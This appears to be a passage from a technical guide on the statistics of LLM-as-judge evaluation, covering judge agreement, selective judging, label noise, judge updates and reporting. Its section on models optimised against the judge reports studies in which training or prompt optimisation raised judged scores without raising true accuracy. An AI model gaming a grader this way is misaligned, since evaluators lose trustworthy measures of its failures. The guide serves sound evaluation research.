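The method assumes that the judges' errors are independent once the true label is known. This assumption makes it possible to estimate accuracy from agreement. Suppose half of all outputs have true label 1, and three judges are each right 80% of the time, whichever the true label is. If their errors are independent, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. An evaluator who sees that every pair agrees 68% of the time can solve for the judges' accuracy and get 80%, as long as the judges are better than chance.

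Judges also agree when they make the same errors, which leads the method to overestimate their accuracy. If the same three judges have an error correlation of 0.44, each pair agrees 82% of the time, and solving the equation gives an accuracy of 90% instead of 80%. Judging more outputs makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. In the extreme case, three copies of the same judge always agree, and their estimated accuracy is 100%.

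Such an error can badly distort a corrected score. Suppose an evaluator uses these estimates on a model that fails 5% of the time. A judge that is wrong 20% of the time in each direction reports a failure rate of 23% on average. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives 5% with the true error rates, but 16% with estimated error rates of 10%.

In Kohli's experiments, the Dawid–Skene method also did little to improve the panel's verdicts. It was 1.3 points less accurate than a plain majority vote on MNLI, 0.8 points more accurate on AlphaNLI, and within 0.1 points on the other two datasets. Some models allow for dependence between judges, but they replace the independence assumption with another that may not be testable from the verdicts alone. A random sample of human labels avoids this problem.

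### Accepting only confident verdicts

In selective judging, the evaluator accepts a verdict only if the judge is confident enough, and passes the remaining outputs to a stronger judge or a person. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, choose the confidence threshold so that accepted verdicts meet a target error rate. The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose a target error rate, such as 10%, and the chance of missing it that is acceptable, also 10% here.
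2. Draw a random calibration set and collect a human label, a judge verdict and a confidence score for each output.
3. Starting with a strict threshold, count the accepted verdicts and how many of them are wrong, and calculate an exact (Clopper–Pearson) upper bound on their error rate.
4. Lower the threshold in small steps for as long as the bound stays within the target, and keep the last threshold that passed.
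5. On new outputs, accept verdicts at or above that threshold and pass on the rest.

The table shows a hypothetical calibration set of 500 outputs.

| Confidence threshold | Verdicts accepted | Wrong | Observed error | 90% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.85 | 200 | 11 | 5.5% | 8.2% |
| 0.75 | 300 | 22 | 7.3% | 9.7% |
| 0.65 | 400 | 38 | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The evaluator chooses 0.75, which gives 60% coverage (the share of verdicts accepted). At 0.65 the observed error is still under 10%, but the sample is too small to rule out a true error rate above 10%.

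Testing several thresholds needs no further correction, because their order is fixed. The evaluator can end up at a threshold whose true error rate is over the target only if the strictest such threshold passed its test, and the chance of that is at most 10%. The first threshold tested must leave at least 22 accepted verdicts, because fewer can't bring the bound below 10% even if none are errors.

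The guarantee holds for any confidence score, but a poor score leads to low coverage. Jung and colleagues found that the probability a judge assigns to its own verdict overstates its agreement with people. They instead prompt the judge several times, each time with example verdicts meant to represent a different annotator, and average the resulting probabilities. For GPT-4 Turbo on one dataset, this reduced the average gap between confidence and actual agreement from 0.22 to 0.10.

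*Trust or Escalate* tested a sequence of three judges, in which Mistral-7B passed uncertain cases to GPT-3.5, which in turn passed uncertain cases to GPT-4 Turbo. On pairs of summaries, the target was 90% agreement with the human majority. The method accepted 56% of verdicts and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data, close to the intended success rate of 90%. Choosing GPT-4 Turbo's threshold by its observed error, without the upper bound, met the target in only 47.5% of splits. On Chatbot Arena comparisons with an 85% target, the three-judge method accepted 63% of verdicts and met the target 91% of the time, with GPT-4 Turbo needed for only 17.5% of the accepted verdicts. When the calibration and test data came from different models, it still met the target 91% of the time but accepted only 55% of verdicts.

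### Searching for evidence before abstaining

In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), an LLM judge first decides from memory whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If it is not confident enough, it reads three web search results and decides again. If it is still uncertain under a separate threshold, it abstains.

They tested the method on 2,000 questions from each of four datasets, using half of each for calibration, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. The table shows the results when Qwen3-14B judged answers from the smaller Qwen3-8B.

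| | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, 10% target | 78% | 5% | 89% | 26% |
| Coverage, 20% target | 100% | 81% | 100% | 86% |
| Error among accepted, 20% target | 14% | 18% | 12% | 18% |
| Coverage without search, 20% target | 87% | 14% | 15% | 35% |

Search greatly increased coverage on three of the four datasets, mainly by making the judge more accurate. On PopQA, the judge was right 65% of the time from memory and 88% with search results. The 20% target is loose for a judge this accurate, but coverage can fall sharply on harder questions when the target is tightened to 10%.

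The average error rate stayed within the target in every combination of judge, model and dataset, but Badshah and colleagues prove their guarantee only for a pair of thresholds fixed in advance. Their main method searches for the pair with the highest coverage on the calibration data. With 1,000 calibration outputs there can be a million pairs, and some may appear to meet the target by luck. They also offer a version with a Bonferroni correction, which restores the guarantee but requires more accepted verdicts. With a million pairs and a 20% target, even a pair with no errors needs at least 76 accepted verdicts to pass, compared with 14 for a single pair fixed in advance.

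In the main experiments, another language model assigned the true labels by comparing each answer with reference answers. The measured error is therefore disagreement with that labeling model, and it does not reveal the labeling model's mistakes.

### Why accepted verdicts can give a biased score

The selective guarantee limits the error rate among accepted verdicts but not the error in a model's overall score, because the accepted outputs are not a random sample. In *Trust or Escalate*, human annotators agreed with one another 90% of the time on outputs that the judges accepted and 82% of the time on outputs where the judges abstained.

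Suppose a model answers 600 easy questions and 400 hard ones. It gets 80% of the easy ones right and 30% of the hard ones, so its true score is 60%. The judge is confident on 540 easy questions and 80 hard ones, and all of those verdicts are correct.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Total | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 60.0% |
| Accepted verdicts | 540 | 80 | 620 | 73.5% |
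| Passed on | 60 | 320 | 380 | 37.9% |

Averaging only the accepted verdicts overstates the score by 13.5 points, even though the judge made no errors. If the evaluator knew only that at most 10% of the accepted verdicts were wrong, the true score could be anywhere from 39% to 90%.

The evaluator can fix this by having people label a random sample of the 380 remaining answers and weighting the two groups by size: 0.62 × 73.5% + 0.38 × 37.9% = 60%. A sample of 100 would give a standard error under 2 points. If accepted verdicts may contain errors, people should label a random sample of those too. The result is then the stratified PPI++ estimate described earlier, with the judge's confidence defining the groups.

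Comparing two models on accepted verdicts is also a problem if the judge abstains more often on one of them, because their averages would then cover different questions. With a 20% target on HotpotQA, Qwen3-14B accepted 86% of its verdicts on Qwen3-8B's answers but only 53% on those of Llama 3.1 70B.

When failures are rare, the selective guarantee also doesn't rule out the useless judge described earlier, which labels everything "good". If that judge is always confident, then on a calibration set of 500 outputs with 25 failures, the upper bound on its error rate is 6.5%. It therefore meets a 10% target with full coverage while missing every failure. A safety evaluation also needs the TPR over all outputs, counting a failure as missed if the judge neither flags it nor passes it on for review.

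## Where the guarantees stop and what to report

The tests and corrections in the earlier sections treat the human label as the truth and the sampled outputs as typical of the model's outputs in use. Feng and colleagues, for example, assume that the prompt and the answer together determine the true label, and that both sets of labelled outputs are independent draws from the same source. If one of these assumptions fails, the error can be larger than any stated margin, and collecting more labels in the same way does not reduce it.

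### Errors and disagreement in the human labels

A certificate bounds the rate at which the agreed labelling procedure records failures. If labellers make mistakes, this recorded rate differs from the rate of real failures, and the difference matters most when failures are rare.

Suppose a model fails 1% of the time, and people mislabel 5% of failures and 5% of good outputs. They will label 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99, or 5.9%, of the outputs as failures, and only about one in six of these will be real. A model that never failed would still get a recorded failure rate of 5%, so no number of these labels could certify that its failure rate is below 1%.

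An evaluator who knew both error rates exactly could move the limit on the recorded failure rate to 5.9%, as the noisy test does for a judge. Distinguishing a flawless model's recorded rate of 5.0% from 5.9% would then take about 4,000 labels for 80% power, compared with 299 error-free labels. But the error rates are estimates. If people actually mislabelled 4% of good outputs rather than 5%, a model that fails 2% of the time would have a recorded rate of 5.8% and appear to meet the limit. If the evaluator knows only that up to 5% of labels are wrong, even an unlimited sample with no recorded failures is compatible with a failure rate of 5%.

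Correcting a judge against such labels can make its estimate of the failure rate less accurate. Suppose a judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.01, and its errors are independent of the human labelers' errors. It flags 1.9% of this model's outputs. Measured against the human labels, its TPR appears to be 0.15, because most of the outputs that people labeled as failures are good. The Rogan–Gladen correction then raises the estimate from 1.9% to 5.9%, and PPI gives the same result on average.

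To check for this, evaluators can relabel a random sample using a more careful procedure, including outputs recorded as good. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of judges that detect harmful answers, rechecked 90 of its outsourced labels and agreed with about 95% of them. With only 90 labels, that result is compatible with disagreement rates from about 1% to 12%.

A second person can also review every recorded failure. In the example, this lowers the recorded rate from 5.9% to 1.15% if the two people's mistakes are independent. The second review does not recover failures the first person missed, and the evaluator has to use the same two-step procedure for every human label.

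On some tasks, people disagree without anyone being wrong. Suppose everyone accepts 90% of a model's answers, and 40% of people consider each of the remaining 10% a failure. The failure rate then depends on how the evaluator combines the votes.

| Labelling procedure | Recorded failure rate |
|---|---|
| One randomly chosen person per answer | 4.0% |
| Majority of 3 people | 3.5% |
| Majority of 101 people | 0.2% |
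| Failure if any of 3 people objects | 7.8% |

With a limit of 5%, the model passes under the first three procedures and fails under the last. None of these procedures is the correct one, so the evaluator has to choose one before seeing the results and should publish how the votes split.

Feng and colleagues assume that each answer has a fixed true label, which does not hold when a random person labels each answer. Their test still works if a new person is drawn at random from the same pool for every label, and the certificate then describes the pool's average verdict. If one person labels everything, it describes that person's standards.

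### Changes in the judge's error rates

A judge's TPR and FPR are averages over a particular mix of outputs, so they can change when the mix does. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, for example, the same judge grading the same model had a much lower J in biology than in mathematics. An evaluator who knows the new mix can estimate the rates for each type of prompt and reweight them, but needs enough human labels for every type.

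Safety tests deliberately change the mix by including prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used 100 harmful requests, four open-weight models and several methods of attack. People labelled 6,642 of the answers, and four specialised safety judges graded them. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. When the models received the requests without any attack, one judge was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. On a balanced set, these figures give a J of −0.10 and 0.16.

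These figures describe hard cases, because people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, and rated 22% of those harmful. Obvious refusals, which most judges get right, were mostly absent. Suppose the first judge flags 100 of 1,000 answers, including all 22 harmful ones, and a second judge guesses at random on those 100 but correctly passes the other 900. The second judge's FPR is 50% on the flagged answers but only 4% overall. It still flags about 50 answers as harmful, of which only about 11 are, so a low overall FPR does not make its count reliable.

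The four judges also date from 2024 or earlier, and current general-purpose models may do better. The study is good evidence that accuracy on ordinary test sets does not carry over to attacks, but weak evidence about how accurate a newer judge would be.

The study also proposes a benchmark of the 41 requests on which the judges did best, which raises their average accuracy to 70%. Part of this gain is probably luck, because the study used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure accuracy. A score on this benchmark also doesn't measure performance on the other 59 requests.

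Error rates can also change over time. Developers update hosted models, sometimes without notice, and even an improvement in the judge can invalidate a certificate. In the 400-label example, the threshold of 0.114 relied on an FPR of 0.05. If an update lowers the FPR to 0.02 and leaves the TPR at 0.90, a model exactly at the 10% limit has a judged rate of 0.02 + 0.88 × 0.10, or 0.108, and passes about 98% of the time.

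After the judge is updated, the evaluator can rerun it on the stored calibration outputs and use McNemar's test to compare the old and new verdicts. At two cents per label, rerunning 400 outputs costs $8. If the updated judge drops 12 of its 19 false alarms and adds one, the p-value is 0.003. The evaluator can then recalculate TPR and FPR from the existing human labels. Pinning the judge's version prevents such changes for as long as that version remains available.

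Checking an update to the graded model takes more work, because the stored outputs come from the old version and people have to label a new random sample.

### Models optimised against the judge

Training a model to score well with a judge rewards both correct answers and wrong answers that the judge accepts. Those wrong answers raise the judge's FPR on the model's outputs, so calibration data from before the training no longer applies.

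Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered questions, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and trained on its verdicts. Zhou measured the model's true accuracy separately, using the answer key, which was not used in training.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
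| True accuracy | 21% | 20% |
| Share the judge marked correct | 72% | 94% |
| Judge's FPR | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Judge's J | 0.31 | 0.06 |

(The first two rows average three training runs, and the last two come from one of them.)

Correcting the final score with the old calibration data would give badly misleading estimates. The Rogan–Gladen estimate would be (0.94 − 0.65) / 0.31, or about 92%. PPI would give 43% and PPI++ about 27%. PPI++ comes closest to the true accuracy because it stays near the old accuracy, which happened not to change.

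When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the answer key, accuracy rose by three points and the gap between the judge's score and true accuracy stayed the same. This is good evidence that the judge's reward caused the inflation.

Using a different judge for the final evaluation helped only partly. The larger Qwen3-14B, which was not used in training, accepted 57% of the model's wrong answers before training and 77% after. Even a panel of judges from three developers, which accepted an answer only if every judge approved it, accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 55% after.

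Zhou's main result comes from small models that had to answer without reasoning first. When the models could reason step by step, the gap between the judge's score and true accuracy was only 9 to 13 points. The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so accurate models leave less room for inflation. For a model that fails 12% of the time, the gap is at most 12 points, but the model could still be wrongly certified as safe under a 10% failure limit if the judge overlooked enough of its failures.

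*More Convincing, Not More Correct* also tests a remedy in which the judge writes down its own answer before using the model's. This reduces the judge's FPR on wrong answers from 0.72 to 0.01, because it then accepts a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake. The method suits questions whose answers the judge can match exactly, so it is little help with open-ended or safety tasks.

A stronger judge may at least slow the process. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that, within one model family, models learn to exploit weaker judges faster than stronger ones.

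Selecting outputs or prompts by the judge's score can have the same effect without any training. Zhou found this when a judge picked the best of several answers to coding and competition mathematics problems. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that rewrote a system's prompt so that every explanation began with stock phrases containing the judge's preferred keywords. The phrases raised the score but added no content.

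Choosing between versions of a model is a milder case. Suppose 20 versions each answer correctly 80% of the time, but the judge's FPR varies across versions with a standard deviation of 5 points. With many judge labels, the version that scores highest will have an FPR about 9 points above average, which adds nearly 2 points to its score.

A developer can check for this problem by having people label outputs from before and after optimisation, then comparing the gain in those labels with the gain in the judge's score. If only the judge's score rises, the optimisation has probably exploited the judge's errors. Keeping the certifying judge out of training and selection reduces the risk, but different judges often make the same errors, so people should also label a new random sample of the final model's outputs.

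### Prompts outside the sample

A guarantee covers the population of prompts the evaluator sampled from. The US standards agency NIST, in its report AI 800-3, separates a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Generalising to that population adds uncertainty, because the benchmark's questions are only a sample from it. Neither figure covers kinds of prompts missing from the benchmark.

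Suppose U is the upper bound on the failure rate for the kinds of prompts in the sample, and a share s of future prompts are of other kinds. In the worst case, the model fails on all of those, and its overall failure rate is

(1 − s)·U + s.

If U is 3%, the overall rate is certain to stay below 5% only if s is less than about 2%. A developer can estimate s by drawing a random sample of real prompts after release and counting how many fit none of the evaluated categories. The developer can also use new human labels on such a sample to check whether the failure rate has changed, but only after people have started using the model.

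A failure rate per output can also understate the risk from users who try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* therefore asks evaluators to state whether a result describes a single attempt or a user who asks the same question in hundreds of ways.

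### Measuring the wrong property

A rate can be precise and correctly adjusted but still measure a different property from the one claimed. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply with the request, even if the instructions it gave would not have worked. This is a reasonable measure of whether safeguards hold, but it probably overstates how often the model gives dangerous help.

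In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the construct validity of seven judges in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. The judges decided whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence, and the researchers made small edits to the claims. Some edits changed only the style, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Human annotators confirmed that the other edits changed the correct verdict.

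The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the style edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. They were better at noticing when a claim covered more cases, such as "all basins" instead of "this basin", than when it became more certain, such as "improves" instead of "may improve". All seven judges showed this difference, which averaged 12 percentage points. The study covers only one kind of judgment, so judges may respond better to changes that affect safety or factual accuracy.

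If the human labels capture the right property, a judge's insensitivity lowers its J, and the usual corrections account for it. The corrections fail when people respond to the same superficial features as the judge. Chen, Chen and colleagues found that a simple predictor that used only surface features, such as length, reproduced 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench. Those votes may still be right, because better answers may also be longer or tidier. But a judge could agree with people fairly often on that benchmark without assessing quality.

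Evaluators can run the same kind of test on their own task. They take 50 outputs and make two edited copies of each, one with a small edit that changes the correct verdict and one with a small edit that does not. They then count how often the judge's verdict changes for each kind of edit. At this sample size, a rate near 32% has a margin of error of about 13 points. Both kinds of edit are necessary, because a judge that always gives the same verdict would get a perfect score on the edits that should not change it.

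### What to report

Official guidance covers only part of what a reader needs to assess a judge-based result. *Best Practice* (2026), written by a group of government bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends checking automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample, using the same grader for every model, and checking the grader for bias. It does not cover how to interpret results.

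NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) announced a draft guide, AI 800-2, with a section on analysing and reporting results. According to Arawjo, the draft calls for confidence intervals, but such guidelines often leave evaluators to choose the statistical methods.

The Canadian institute's guidance, published in July 2026, specifies what to disclose. The table compares this guidance with the items that methods in the earlier sections depend on.

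| Item | What to state | In the Canadian guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The property, the limit or margin, the null hypothesis and α | Purpose and metric only |
| Sampling | The source of the prompts, how the evaluator drew them, and which are related | Source and content of the dataset |
| Human labels | Who labelled, their instructions, how votes combine, and the results of relabelling | Instructions to labellers |
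| Judge | Exact version, full prompt, settings and number of runs | Prompt and version |
| Calibration set | Size, number of true 1s and 0s, random or balanced, date, and whether it helped choose the judge | Extent of human checks |
| Judge's errors | TPR and FPR with intervals, for each graded model | No |
| Correction | The estimator, with the raw and human-only rates beside it | Spot checks only |
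| Uncertainty | An interval that includes the error from calibration | Confidence intervals |
| Optimisation | Whether anyone used the judge to train or select the model | No |
| Multiple tests | All models, judges and prompts tried, and any adjustment | No |
| Stopping rule | When labelling was to end, and how often anyone looked at the results | No |

The Canadian institute suggests that human spot checks can catch and correct a judge's systematic errors. But small checks can miss a lot, and spot checks correct a score only if the evaluator uses their results in an estimator such as PPI++.

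Reporting the error rate for each criterion can show where to improve the judge. In Zhu's study, a judge checked short answers against checklists, and five of the 130 checklist points accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. A team with those figures could rewrite the instructions for those five points before considering a new judge.

Current practice falls well short of this list. Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 papers on AI benchmarks, only 16% of which reported any statistics. Arawjo also searched the full text of a major computer science library for "prediction-powered inference" and found only ten results.

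A complete report can be short. For the 400-label example, it could state that the evaluator tested the claim of a failure rate below 10% on last month's user prompts, at α = 5%, against the null hypothesis of 10% or more. It would add that two people labelled each of 400 randomly drawn outputs, a third settled disagreements, and they found 20 failures. The exact upper bound is 7.2%, so the model passes under the rule chosen in advance.

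The report would then give the judge's version and prompt. The judge caught 18 of the 20 failures (90%, with a 95% interval from 68% to 99%) and flagged 19 of the 380 good outputs (5%, with an interval from 3% to 8%). With 10,000 further judge labels, the PPI++ estimate of the failure rate is 5.0%, with an interval from 3.3% to 6.7%. The evaluator tested one model once, after collecting all the labels, and the developer had not used this judge to train or select that model.
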